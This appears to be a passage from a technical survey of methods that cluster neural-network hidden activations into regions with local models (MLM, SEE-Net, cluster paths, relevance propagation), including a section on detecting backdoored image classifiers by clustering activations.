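If we replace h₁ with ρ(0.1x₁) and the output with 10h₁ + h₂ in the eight-point example, the network still computes |x₁|, but its hidden activations become (0.3, 0), (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3). The best split now separates the two points with x₁ = −3 from the other six. Its W is about 1.4, compared with 4.0 for the split by sign. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different regions.

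Standardising each unit removes the arbitrary factor. But it also gives a unit that the later layers barely use the same influence as one on which the output depends heavily. Abedsoltan and colleagues use the outgoing weights to avoid both problems. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, they describe each input by the share that each unit contributes,

pⱼ = |aⱼ|hⱼ / Σₗ |aₗ|hₗ,

where hⱼ is the activation of unit j and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. Any rescaling of a unit cancels out in the product |aⱼ|hⱼ.

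In both versions of the eight-point network, the vector p is (1, 0) for every positive x₁ and (0, 1) for every negative one, so k-means separates the two groups perfectly. The same formula corrects the border in the example with inputs between −1 and 3, where k-means on the plain activations put it near 1.2. The formula doesn't carry over directly to layers further from the output, because a unit there affects the output through many paths.

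### Reducing the number of dimensions

Hidden activations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes ordinary distance less effective for distinguishing near points from far ones. A common remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original dimensions with a smaller set of combinations that capture most of the variation. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), a study of networks that model interactions between atoms, kept enough components to preserve 90% of the variance. For one network, that took from 2 to 156 components, depending on the layer and on how the study summarised the activations.

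The same study used whitening, which rescales the components to have equal variance, to check whether a few dominant directions were obscuring the groups. Whitening is useful for this check, but routine use works against the reason for using hidden activations, because it shrinks any important differences that training has enlarged and magnifies small variations that may be noise.

Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent combinations, gave Chen and colleagues better results than PCA. They used ten components, though six or fourteen worked about equally well. Sohoni and colleagues usually found better clusters after applying UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. For some datasets they reduced each activation to one number, its position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. This crudely picks out inputs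 that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong, and it clearly outperformed UMAP on their bird dataset. It would do little to find groups that the network classifies correctly for different reasons.

### Choosing k and describing the regions

The number of clusters, k, can be chosen from the clusters alone, usually with the silhouette score. This score compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 when clusters are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. A high score doesn't confirm that the local models will be faithful, so an alternative is to choose k by measuring their fidelity.

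Chen and colleagues always used k = 2, so k-means produced two clusters whether or not anyone had tampered with the images. Untouched classes had silhouette scores of 0.11 or less and most tampered classes scored at least 0.13, but two tampered classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. A threshold on the score would therefore miss some real divisions or accept some false ones.

Sohoni and colleagues inspected their clusters by eye and found that k-means and a related method, Gaussian mixtures, often failed to separate small groups, even when these stood well apart. W is a sum over all points, so dividing a large group can lower it more than isolating a small one. To find the small groups, they split each cluster into five and kept only the pieces that had enough members and a better silhouette score than before.

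Sohoni and colleagues retrained a network to do well on every cluster, then measured its accuracy on the digit it classified worst. This accuracy rose from 95.0% with 2 clusters per class to 96.3% with 5, then fell to 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100. These figures measure accuracy against true labels, so the best k for faithful local models could differ.

Once the regions exist, we can describe the inputs they contain or the network's behaviour on them. To describe the inputs, Chen and colleagues average the images in each cluster or arrange them in a mosaic. They also clustered film reviews labelled negative, some of which were positive reviews that they had mislabelled and marked with the signature "travelerthehorse". The main topic words of the smaller cluster included the signature, "good" and "fun". *Provenance Networks* (2025) ran k-means on the hidden activations of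 5,842 handwritten fours and displayed the four images nearest to each centroid, which showed different styles of writing the digit. Attaoui and colleagues cite a user study from their earlier work in which analysts could identify why the network had failed from five random images per cluster.

These summaries show what a region contains but not how the output depends on the features inside it. For example, a user may learn that a region consists of fours with an open top without learning which pixels the network relies on. Learning that requires a local model, and for images even a linear model has one coefficient per pixel.

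### Direct comparisons with input clustering

Few studies hold the data, k and the local model fixed and change only whether k-means clusters inputs or hidden activations. *Regional Explanations* made a controlled comparison between clustering by inputs and clustering by feature importance, but didn't test hidden activations. The closest comparison is by Chen and colleagues, who kept the data and k the same but fitted no local models.

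Chen and colleagues studied backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and gives them the wrong label, so that the trained network makes the same mistake whenever the pattern appears. They did this to a dataset of handwritten digits by inverting a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelling each altered digit as the next one up. The images labelled 6 then included real sixes and altered fives. The network classifies both as 6, but for different reasons, which makes this a good test of whether clustering can separate two rules that produce the same output.

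For each label, they reduced the images to ten independent components and ran k-means with k = 2. They did the same with the activations of the last hidden layer. The table shows how well each clustering separated the altered images from the genuine ones when 10% of the images with each label were altered. Accuracy is the share of images placed in the correct group, and F1 is high only if the method finds most of the altered images and raises few false alarms.

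| Points given to k-means | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| Hidden activations | 99.97% | 99.96% |

Labelling every image genuine would have given 90% accuracy, so the pixel clusters were almost useless. The likely reason is the same as in the eight-point example. Handwriting varies a lot between images, and if only one image in ten is altered, splitting by handwriting style can lower W more than splitting off the altered images.

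When a third of the images were altered, clustering the pixels improved to an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 of 86.4%, while clustering the hidden activations was again nearly perfect. The hidden layer thus helped most when the region was small. Chen and colleagues also detected altered traffic signs and film reviews with 100% accuracy, but they didn't try clustering the raw inputs for these because doing so had worked so badly on the digits.

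*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two groups' hidden activations overlap when the pattern is subtle, for instance when the attacker changes a single pixel in small colour photographs. Subgroups can also overlap when the network has no separate rule for them. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues merged sevens, eights and nines into one class. The altered images were still separate, but the three digits were much less distinct from one another, probably because training had never required the network to tell them apart.

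In research on subclasses, Sohoni and colleagues clustered the activations of two networks, one trained on the task at hand and the other, BiT, already trained on a huge collection of images. They didn't cluster raw pixels for comparison. One task was to classify faces as blond or not blond, and only 6% of the blond faces were male. The task network produced a cluster that contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. BiT's best cluster contained at least 68% of the blond men, and they made up at least 93% of it. The task network gave better results on the other three datasets. For the handwritten digits, where eights were rare, BiT never put the eights in a cluster of their own.

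Attaoui and colleagues also found an advantage for features from another network. They compared 99 ways of grouping the images on which a network fails, using failures with known causes such as poor lighting. The best method took features from a network trained on general photographs, reduced them with UMAP and clustered them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense areas. On average, the best methods produced clusters in which 94.3% of the images shared a cause, and they found 96.7% of the causes. These methods did better than those based on relevance maps from the failing network.

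That counts against assuming that a network's own internals always give the most useful groups. But the causes in this test were visible properties of the images, which favours features that describe images well in general. Like pixels, features from another network also have a basic weakness for describing a particular network's behaviour, because they would be the same even if that network followed completely different rules.

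Abedsoltan and colleagues come closer to the full procedure because they fit a separate predictor in each region. They generated data with 2 to 50 groups and 20 features, ten that identified the group and ten that determined the output. They trained a ReLU network, froze it, calculated each input's contribution shares p, and ran k-means on these shares with k set to the true number of groups. They then fitted a kernel method in each cluster and assigned new inputs to the cluster with the nearest centroid. Kernel methods predict from similar training examples and are more flexible than linear models.

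The combined predictor had a clearly lower error than a single predictor of the same type fitted to all the data, and its error approached that of predictors fitted to the true groups. The hidden layer therefore contained most of the information needed to recover the groups. The experiment did not test whether k-means on the inputs would have done as well. Clustering the inputs might have split the data along the wrong features, especially with many groups, because the group centres all lie at distance 1 from the origin, while the ten features that determine the output have a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

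Some of the improvement may also have come from features calculated from the network's weights, which Abedsoltan and colleagues gave to each local predictor but not to the single predictor. They fitted and tested the predictors on the true outputs, so the experiment measures accuracy, not fidelity.

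## Can one linear model per region stand in for the network?

Abedsoltan and colleagues used flexible kernel predictors in their clusters. Linear models are easier to read, but a linear model can replace a network only on inputs where the network's output is close to linear. Two related methods search the hidden layers for such groups of inputs. Seo and colleagues built the first, the Mixture of Linear Models (MLM), to replace a network with a simpler predictor. The second, SEE-Net, trains the regions and the network together.

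### How MLM forms its regions

If a group of inputs stays on a nearly straight stretch of the nonlinear function at every layer, the network is nearly linear on the whole group, because a chain of linear functions is itself linear. MLM therefore groups inputs that fall into the same cluster at every layer:

1. Cluster the hidden activations of each layer separately with a Gaussian mixture.
2. Put inputs in the same fine group if they share a cluster at every layer.
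3. Generate 100 artificial inputs around the mean of each fine group and label them with the network.
4. Fit a linear model in each fine group to its real and artificial inputs together.
5. Merge fine groups whose linear models make similar predictions, and fit one new linear model to each merged group.
6. For a new input, average the predictions of these models, with weights calculated from the input.

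The merged groups are the regions, which Seo and colleagues call EPICs, for "Explainable Prediction-induced Input Clusters".

A Gaussian mixture models the activations z of a layer as a sum of bell-shaped clusters,

p(z) = Σₖ πₖ φ(z | μₖ, Σₖ),

where πₖ is the share of points in cluster k, μₖ is its mean, and the covariance matrix Σₖ describes how far the cluster spreads in each direction. A point goes to the cluster with the largest πₖφ(z | μₖ, Σₖ). k-means compares only the distances to the means, which amounts to assuming that all clusters have the same size and the same round shape.

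Suppose one cluster has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an equally large cluster has mean 10 and standard deviation 4. The point 4 is closer to the first mean, so a nearest-centroid rule assigns it to the first cluster. But it lies four standard deviations from the first mean and only one and a half from the second, so the mixture assigns it to the second cluster.

A mixture also avoids most of the scaling problem that affects k-means if each cluster has its own spread for each unit. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten multiplies its estimated spread by ten, so the assignments don't change. But a mixture has more quantities to estimate. For a layer of 30 units, a full covariance matrix has 465 distinct entries per cluster. A ReLU unit that is off for a whole cluster has no spread, so software usually has to add a little variance to avoid dividing by zero.

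### From fine groups to regions

Combining clusters across layers can produce many groups, most of them empty. On hourly bicycle rental data, Seo and colleagues used 100 clusters in each of three layers, which allows a million combinations, but only 1,712 contained any inputs. On Californian house prices, six clusters per layer allowed 216 combinations, and 64 contained inputs.

Many fine groups have too few examples to fit a linear model. On one medical dataset, MLM divided 388 patients with 73 features into 77 fine groups, or about five patients each. The artificial inputs provide the extra examples, since the network can label as many as needed.

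The artificial inputs can be misleading, however. Inputs that share hidden clusters may be far apart in input space, so their mean may fall where the network follows another rule. Suppose a network applies rule A when a feature s is below −1 or above 1, and rule B in between. A fine group with members at s = −2 and s = 2 has its mean at s = 0, so the network labels the artificial inputs there by rule B. Random noise also turns yes-or-no features into fractions that never occur in real data.

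To decide which fine groups to merge, MLM compares their linear models. For groups s and t with models mₛ and mₜ, the disparity is

d(s, t) = (1/N) Σᵥ (mₛ(v) − mₜ(v))²,

where v runs over all N real and artificial inputs in the two groups. Take the absolute-value network and three fine groups, A = {−3, −1}, B = {1, 3} and C = {5, 7}, and ignore the artificial inputs. The means are evenly spaced, so the distance between them gives no reason to merge B with C rather than with A. But B and C have the same model, x, so their disparity is 0. The model of A is −x, so the disparity between A and B is the average of (2x)² over −3, −1, 1 and 3, which is 20.

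Comparing predictions also has an advantage over comparing coefficients. If two features always have the same value, the models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ have different coefficients but identical predictions, so MLM would merge them.

For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, the disparity is the number of inputs on which the two models disagree, divided by twice the number that both assign to class 1. If they disagree on 20 inputs and both assign 40 to class 1, the disparity is 20/80 = 0.25. This version ignores agreement on class 0 and is undefined when there is no input that both models assign to class 1.

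Ward's method merges the fine groups into regions. It starts with every group separate and repeatedly joins the pair whose merger adds least to the total variation within groups. The user decides how many regions to keep.

### Predicting without the hidden layers

A new input could be placed by running it through the network and finding its hidden clusters. Seo and colleagues reject this because nobody could then understand why an input belongs to a region. They instead fit one Gaussian to the original input features of each fine group. A region's density fⱼ is the weighted sum of the Gaussians of its fine groups, and the prediction is

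m̂(x) = Σⱼ γⱼ(x) mⱼ(x), with γⱼ(x) = πⱼfⱼ(x) / Σₗ πₗfₗ(x),

where πⱼ is the share of the training data in region j. If an input has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for two regions whose models predict 100 and 200, the prediction is 110.

The averaging makes the transition between regions smooth, but it complicates the explanation. When a feature changes, both the local predictions and the weights change:

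∇m̂ = Σⱼ γⱼ∇mⱼ + Σⱼ mⱼ∇γⱼ.

The coefficients of the local models give only the first sum. Deep inside a region, where one weight is almost 1, the second sum is close to zero. Near a border it can be large, so someone who reads only the coefficients may get a feature's effect wrong.

The Gaussians also make the method depend on distance in the input space again, which clustering the hidden activations was meant to avoid. For the bicycle data, Seo and colleagues gave the Gaussians a shared covariance matrix to stop large groups from absorbing too many inputs. Two groups with the same mean can then be told apart only by size. This would happen to rules A and B above if the members of both were spread evenly around s = 0.

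### How accurate MLM is

Seo and colleagues tested MLM on five datasets, and the table gives the results on test data. For the three medical tasks it shows AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the other two tasks it shows root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The single linear model is a logistic regression for the medical tasks, a Poisson regression for the bicycle counts and an ordinary linear regression for the house prices.

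| Task | Fine groups | Regions | Single linear model | Network | MLM, fine groups | MLM, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer survival (AUC) | 12 | 10 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Skin cancer survival (AUC) | 77 | 10 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Parkinson's disease from voice (AUC) | 52 | 3 | 0.789 | 0.833 | 0.860 | 0.851 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals (error) | 1,712 | 150 | 140.3 | 47.6 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
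| Californian house prices (error) | 64 | 30 | 0.727 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.584 |

Fitting one linear model per region closed about 79% of the gap between a single linear model and the network on the bicycle data, 68% on house prices and 53% on skin cancer. For kidney cancer, the gain over logistic regression was only 0.003, which means little with 430 patients. Merging the fine groups reduced accuracy somewhat on three of the datasets but improved it for skin cancer, where those groups were tiny.

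The bicycle model showed the largest improvement but is the hardest to read. It has 150 regions and 16 features, so it contains 2,550 coefficients and constants. Many inputs also fall in small regions, where, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge, the predictions resemble those of a nearest-neighbour method. The Parkinson's model has only three regions, but the local model for the largest uses 700 of the 753 voice features, more than the region's 442 training recordings. The local model for the smallest region, which has 29 recordings, has no coefficients and always predicts that the speaker is healthy.

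The house-price model shows the method's value more clearly. In all its local models, higher incomes go with higher prices, but older houses tend to be worth more near the coast and less inland. A single linear model would average these two effects because it has only one coefficient for age.

In the skin cancer model, age has a coefficient of zero in two regions and a clearly negative one in five others. Seo and colleagues suggest that researchers could turn such differences into hypotheses to test on patients. Those tests would need new data. The 77 fine groups contribute 7,700 artificial inputs, about twenty for every real patient, and any confidence interval that treats these inputs as patients will be much too narrow.

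### Why these results don't establish fidelity

The table's figures measure accuracy against the true outcomes. Seo and colleagues wanted an accurate predictor that people could interpret, and they state that MLM is not meant to explain a network in use. They treat the network as an approximation of the best possible prediction function, and use it to guide how the regions are formed and to label extra data.

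The local models are fitted to the true labels for the real inputs and to the network's outputs for the artificial ones. Suppose that in some region the true output is x but the network has learned 0.5x. If the two kinds of input are equally numerous and equally spread out, the local model will have a slope of 0.75, which describes neither the data nor the network. The mix of real and artificial inputs differs between datasets. The house-price data has 20,640 real inputs and 6,400 artificial ones, while the bicycle data has 17,379 real inputs and about 171,000 artificial ones.

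The errors in the table set limits on fidelity. On the bicycle data, the network's error is 47.6 rentals per hour and the regions' error is 66.7. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions must lie between 66.7 − 47.6 = 19.1 and 66.7 + 47.6 = 114.3. If the regions' departures from the network are unrelated to the network's errors, the difference is √(66.7² − 47.6²), or about 47, which is close to the network's own error.

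On the Parkinson's data, the regional linear models had an AUC of 0.851, compared with 0.833 for the network. They predicted better, but the difference is also evidence that they behave differently from the network, because a model that reproduced the network's scores would have had the same AUC.

Seo and colleagues measured agreement with the network directly in one experiment, on the bicycle data. The linear models' predictions got closer to the network's as the number of clusters per layer increased. But that experiment used the fine groups (1,712 in the final model), not the 150 merged regions that a user would read.

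Anyone who wants to use MLM to explain a network can easily fit the local models to the network's outputs instead of the true labels, then compare the models' predictions with the network's on new inputs. The comparison should use the same Gaussian weights as the finished model, because an input that gets the wrong local model will get a poor explanation however good the other models are.

### SEE-Net: training the regions with the network

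MLM finds its clusters before it fits the linear models, so the clustering can't adapt to the models' errors. Seo and Li (2024), in *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, replace each of these steps with one that gradient descent can train. They call a region a "relational class" because it determines how the output relates to the input.

At each hidden layer l of a deep "guidance" network, SEE-Net calculates a vector of cluster probabilities from the activations zₗ:

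ρₗ = softmax((Uₗzₗ + dₗ) / τ).

The matrix Uₗ and the vector dₗ are trainable. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and lowering the temperature τ gives the highest score a larger share. Scores of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1, and 0.98 and 0.02 when τ is 0.25. The borders between these clusters are linear in the activations, as in k-means, but SEE-Net moves them to improve its predictions, whereas k-means places them by choosing centroids that minimize W.

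The Kronecker product then combines the layers by multiplying every probability from one layer by every probability from the next. If an input has probabilities (0.9, 0.1) at one layer and (0.8, 0.2) at another, the four combinations have probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. These combinations are a soft version of MLM's fine groups, and their number grows just as quickly with the number of layers.

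SEE-Net merges the combinations into regions by multiplying their probabilities u by a matrix M, which has one row per region and one column per combination. An entry is 1 if the combination belongs to the region and 0 otherwise. If the first and last combinations above form one region and the middle two form another, the region weights w = Mu are 0.74 and 0.26.

Gradient descent can't train a matrix of zeros and ones, because it works by making small changes. SEE-Net therefore uses stochastic gates, which are random numbers between 0 and 1 that mostly fall close to either end. Their probabilities depend smoothly on trainable parameters, so training can gradually move a combination from one region to another. Some regions may end up empty. On a set of flower photographs, training grouped 25 combinations into four regions, although up to ten were allowed.

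Training has two stages. In the first, the guidance network, the clusters, the gates and the local linear models all learn together to predict the true labels. The second stage trains a linear gate that works without the hidden layers,

v = softmax(Vx + c),

and fits the local models again. It minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ [ L(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ / vᵢⱼ) ].

The first term is the prediction error on the true label yᵢ. The second is zero when the new gate's weights v match the deep network's weights w, and grows as they diverge. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Seo and Li found that training may fail if the linear gate has to learn before useful regions exist, so they separate the stages.

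The finished model is Σⱼ vⱼỹⱼ, where ỹⱼ is the prediction of the j-th local model. For tabular data, it runs without the deep network. For images, it keeps some of the network's early layers, because a linear model of raw pixels would predict poorly. With handwritten digits, for example, the gate uses averages over small patches of the image, and the local models use the output of the guidance network's first convolutional layer.

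### What SEE-Net achieved

The table shows average test AUCs from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The baseline is logistic regression for the digits and the medical data, and a small convolutional network for the two colour image sets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Regions | Baseline | Deep network assigns regions | Final model |
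|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Flowers | 4 | 0.822 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 | at most 6 | 0.728 | 0.859 | 0.775 |
| Skin cancer survival | 4 | 0.739 | 0.720 | 0.761 |
| Parkinson's disease | 2 | 0.765 | 0.815 | 0.778 |

Replacing the deep gate with a linear one did not reduce performance on the digits and reduced it only a little on the flowers. On CIFAR-10 it removed most of the advantage over the baseline. Seo and Li attribute this loss to the lack of simple features that explain such small photographs. The final model's lead over logistic regression on the two medical datasets could easily be due to chance, with p-values of 0.34 and 0.43.

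Seo and Li argue that simple models often do badly because of how people train them, not because of their form. The table only partly supports this. It has no row for the same gate and local models trained without a guidance network, so it can't show how much the guidance contributed. Some of the competing networks were also weak. ConvNeXT, a modern image network, reached an accuracy of only 0.720 on CIFAR-10, where well-trained networks exceed 0.95. When Cheng and colleagues later reran the methods on the bicycle data, MLM and the final SEE-Net model each had a larger error than a single linear model.

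The local models revealed some of the reasons behind individual predictions. In the digit model, a horizontal stroke in the middle was strong evidence for a 3. The model misread a 3 without a clear stroke there as a 7, and a 2 with one as a 3. In one photograph of tulips, the most influential patterns came from the edges of the flower field rather than the flowers. An auditor would want to know this, since the model might fail on tulips in a vase.

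However, an explanation can be long even when there are few regions. The local model for the largest region used 38 of 73 features on the skin cancer data, 391 of 753 on the Parkinson's data and 1,204 of 2,304 on the digits. A reader also has to read the gate's coefficients.

Fidelity is a more basic problem for SEE-Net than for MLM, because there is no independent network for the final model to explain. The guidance network has no output layer, and it learns together with the regions and the local models. The final model could be compared with the version in which the deep network assigns the regions, but the AUCs don't measure how often the two agree. They clearly differ on the skin cancer data, where the deep version had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.720 on new patients, against 0.934 and 0.761 for the final model.

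### Describing a region in terms of the inputs

A region from a hidden layer still needs a description in terms of the inputs. For example, a doctor who learns that age doesn't matter in region 1 also has to know which patients are in it. SEE-Net's linear gate, like the one Cheng and colleagues train for REALM, describes regions with coefficients. MLM's Gaussians give the typical values of each feature in a region. Both descriptions can be hard to take in when there are dozens of features, so Seo and colleagues add two ways of finding shorter ones.

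One method is a greedy search for a few features that separate a region from the rest. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the match between the region's true members and the members the Gaussians identify using only the chosen features. It stops when the F1 score of this match passes a threshold. The Gaussians don't need refitting, because leaving out a feature only means deleting its row and column from the covariance matrix.

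On the house-price data, median income, house age and longitude were enough to identify the largest region with an F1 of 0.84. It consists mostly of districts in east-central California with older houses and below-median incomes. On the Parkinson's data, the largest region contains 442 of the 604 training recordings, so assigning every recording to it would give an F1 of 2 × 442 / (604 + 442) = 0.845 without using any features. Any one of 694 features identified this region with an F1 above 0.8, but the best reached 0.87, only slightly higher than that baseline. The other two regions needed 7 and 13 features.

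The other way is to grow a decision tree that separates a region's members from all other inputs. Seo and colleagues keep the branches that contain enough inputs and a high enough share of members. Each branch gives a list of conditions, such as "this feature is below 0.10 and that one is above 0.06".

The conditions tend to cover only part of a region. For the Parkinson's data, a list of four conditions covered 381 recordings in the largest region, but the best lists for the others covered 75 of 133 and 9 of 29. For the skin cancer data, three lists of about seven conditions each covered 26 of the 59 patients in the largest region. One condition used the number of months the patient had survived, which a doctor could not know in advance. The tree produced no concise conditions for the house-price data. The conditions for one region involved seven features and excluded oddly narrow parts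 of their ranges, such as districts averaging between 1,239.6 and 1,241.8 occupants.

A region may be correct even if its description is poor, because the network may group inputs by a combination of features that no short list of thresholds can express.

### Tracing cluster membership back to the inputs

All these descriptions only approximate the original clusters. For this reason, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) object to decision trees that imitate k-means, since making a tree readable typically makes it less faithful. Their paper, *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, instead rewrites k-means itself as two extra layers of a neural network, without any training.

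For a hidden activation a and a cluster c, the first extra layer has one unit for every other cluster k:

hₖ = 2(μ꜀ − μₖ)·a + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ꜀‖².

This is the k-means gate from the previous section, written as a score. It equals ‖a − μₖ‖² − ‖a − μ꜀‖², so it is positive exactly when a is closer to centroid c than to centroid k. The second layer takes the smallest of these numbers,

f꜀ = minₖ≠꜀ hₖ.

The input belongs to cluster c if f꜀ is positive, because c then beats every other cluster. Adding the two layers on top of the original network gives a single network that maps the input features to a score for membership of c. A negative score doesn't show which cluster the input belongs to, and *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) points out that a full account therefore needs one such network per cluster.

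Kauffmann and colleagues then apply layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its input features. It works backwards from the output, splitting each unit's share among the units that feed into it. At the top, competitor k receives the share

Rₖ = f꜀ exp(−βhₖ) / Σₗ≠꜀ exp(−βhₗ),

where they set β to 1 divided by the average of f꜀ over the data. Suppose that average is 2 and an input has scores of 2 and 10 against two competitors. The closer competitor gets 98% of the relevance, so the explanation is mostly about why the input is in c and not in the next-best cluster. Below this point, ordinary propagation rules apply, and in the simplest of them a unit's share is proportional to its activation times its weight.

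In the eight-input example from the previous section, the centroids were (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −10 has the hidden activation (3, 0). Its squared distances to the centroids are 1 and 13, so f, their difference, is 12. In terms of the two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, f reduces to 4h₁ − 4h₂. The second unit is off, so all 12 points of relevance go to the first. That unit depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets all 12 points and x₂ gets none, even though its value is −10. The user learns that x₁ put this input in its region.

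Kauffmann and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16, an image network. They clustered the activations at different positions within a single picture, so their clusters are parts of an image rather than groups of inputs. The same formulas also apply to whole inputs. For a painting of dogs playing poker, the clusters in a middle layer traced back to edges at particular angles, green background and fur. After the last convolutional block, the clusters traced back to objects such as a lamp, a picture on the wall and the dogs.

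In an earlier version of the work, Kauffmann and colleagues tested the explanations on handwritten digits, with one cluster per digit. For a 3, the relevant pixels included two empty areas on the left; filling them in would turn the 3 into an 8. The researchers also changed pixels in order of relevance and recorded how quickly the membership score fell. It fell faster than with two simple methods based on the score's gradient, but more slowly than with two methods that need more computation. Those two had the advantage of using the same reference images as the test.

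The rewritten network assigns every input exactly as k-means does, but the relevance scores depend on β and on the propagation rules, and other reasonable choices would divide the same total differently. The method also explains one input at a time, so a region with 5,000 members would have 5,000 sets of relevance scores. Regions were meant to replace these separate explanations. Averaging the scores over a region gives a shorter summary, but positive and negative contributions can cancel out. If a large value of a feature puts some inputs in the region and keeps others close to its border, the average may suggest that the feature has no influence on membership.

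## What do sequences of clusters across layers show?

MLM divides inputs into fine groups by their cluster at every layer, then merges most of these groups. Other methods keep the sequence of clusters and use it as the explanation. If an image falls into cluster 4 at the first chosen layer and clusters 0, 0 and 2 at the next three, its path is 4 → 0 → 0 → 2. Images that share a path form a region, and these methods usually describe that region with a predicted class rather than a linear model.

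### Predicting the output from clusters at four layers

An early method of this kind used the clusters from several layers but not yet their sequence. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, started with ResNet-56, a convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At each of four layers they applied deep embedded clustering, which trains a second network to compress every hidden activation into 20 numbers and then adjusts the compression and 15 cluster centres together. An image gets a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the prediction from one layer is

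p(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | zₖ) p(zₖ | x),

where p(zₖ | x) is the probability that image x belongs to cluster k, and p(y | zₖ) is the share of training images in that cluster with label y. Suppose an image belongs with probability 0.8 to a cluster in which 90% of the images are horses, and with probability 0.2 to one in which 10% are. That layer then gives "horse" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The final prediction is the average over the four layers, so a cluster at one layer counts for the same amount whatever clusters the image falls into at the others.

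On test images, these predictions matched the network's 92.3% of the time, a measure called fidelity. They were correct 84.5% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the network. On training images, fidelity and accuracy were both 100%, so testing only on those images would have overstated how well the clusters reproduce the network's predictions. Liu and Arık then tried CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, using its 20 broad labels. Their network for this dataset was right on 59% of images, and fidelity fell to 61%.

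They also ran two user studies. In the first, 18 people picked which of 12 training images was most like a test image. Over 316 trials, they picked one found by the clustering method 130 times and one found by distance in the network's last feature layer 56 times. They picked an image chosen at random from the test image's true narrow category 117 times, so the method's lead over that comparison could easily be chance. Early layers respond to colour and shape, which people also notice, so a method that includes those layers should find images that look alike. The study therefore doesn't establish that the network treats those images alike.

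In the second study, 16 people rated their trust in a network that detects defects in magnetic tiles. They saw its prediction and three training images offered as support. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 2.59 when the supporting images were random, 3.67 when the clustering method chose them, and 3.91 when it chose only among images with the predicted label. But restricting the choice to the predicted label removes the images that might have shown a user that the prediction was wrong.

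More trust is not evidence that an explanation is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people without AI experience who had first chosen a different answer from the AI's. If the AI's suggestion came with a text explanation, they switched to it 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including incorrect ones. A study of trust would have to compare ratings for right and wrong predictions to find out whether the explanations help people tell them apart. That comparison still wouldn't test whether the explanations describe the network.

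### From clusters to paths

In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) ran k-means separately on each layer's hidden activations, then counted how many training images went from each cluster to each cluster in the next layer. They drew the counts as a Sankey diagram, in which wider bands represent more images.

Their network classified handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy. They used 30 clusters for its second layer and 15 for its third, and left out the first because they expected it to contain only basic image filters. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros. They began in four different clusters, corresponding to four ways of writing the digit, and met in a single cluster at the next layer. The paths that very few images followed showed unusual cases, such as zeros that passed through a cluster made up almost entirely of sixes.

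İrsoy and Alpaydın took the idea of comparing images at every layer from Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method that finds the training images closest to a new one at each layer. Clustering needs much less storage because it only has to keep the centroids. With a million training images, four layers of 512 units and four bytes per number, all the activations take about 8 gigabytes, while 50 centroids per layer take 0.4 megabytes.

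Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) developed the same idea in *Cluster Paths* and added ways to measure how well it works. They run k-means at each of L layers and write the path of an input x as a tuple,

P(x) = (c₁, c₂, …, c_L),

where c_l is the number of the nearest centroid at layer l. They usually begin at the first hidden layer whose activations are related to the classes, and often include the output scores as the last layer.

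### Four measures of a set of paths

**Complexity** is the number of paths that could occur. With K_l clusters at layer l, it is

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L.

**Purity** is the share of inputs that belong to the most common true class on their path:

purity = (1/n) Σ_P maxⱼ n_Pⱼ,

where n is the number of inputs and n_Pⱼ is the number on path P with label j. If one path holds 57 cats and 3 dogs, and another holds 10 cats and 30 dogs, the purity is (57 + 30)/100 = 0.87.

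**Decision-alignment faithfulness** is the fidelity of a model that sees only the path. Kroeger and Bindschaedler turn each path into a list of zeros and ones, with a single 1 for each layer. With three clusters per layer, the path 0 → 2 → 1 becomes 100 001 010. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the network's output from this list. With the forest written as g and the network as f,

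fidelity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(P(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ)].

The bracket is 1 when the predictions match and 0 when they don't. In the tests, the forest has 100 trees and learns from 80% of the paths.

**Path agreement** measures how stable the paths are. If x′ is a slightly altered copy of x, and d is the number of layers at which their clusters differ, then

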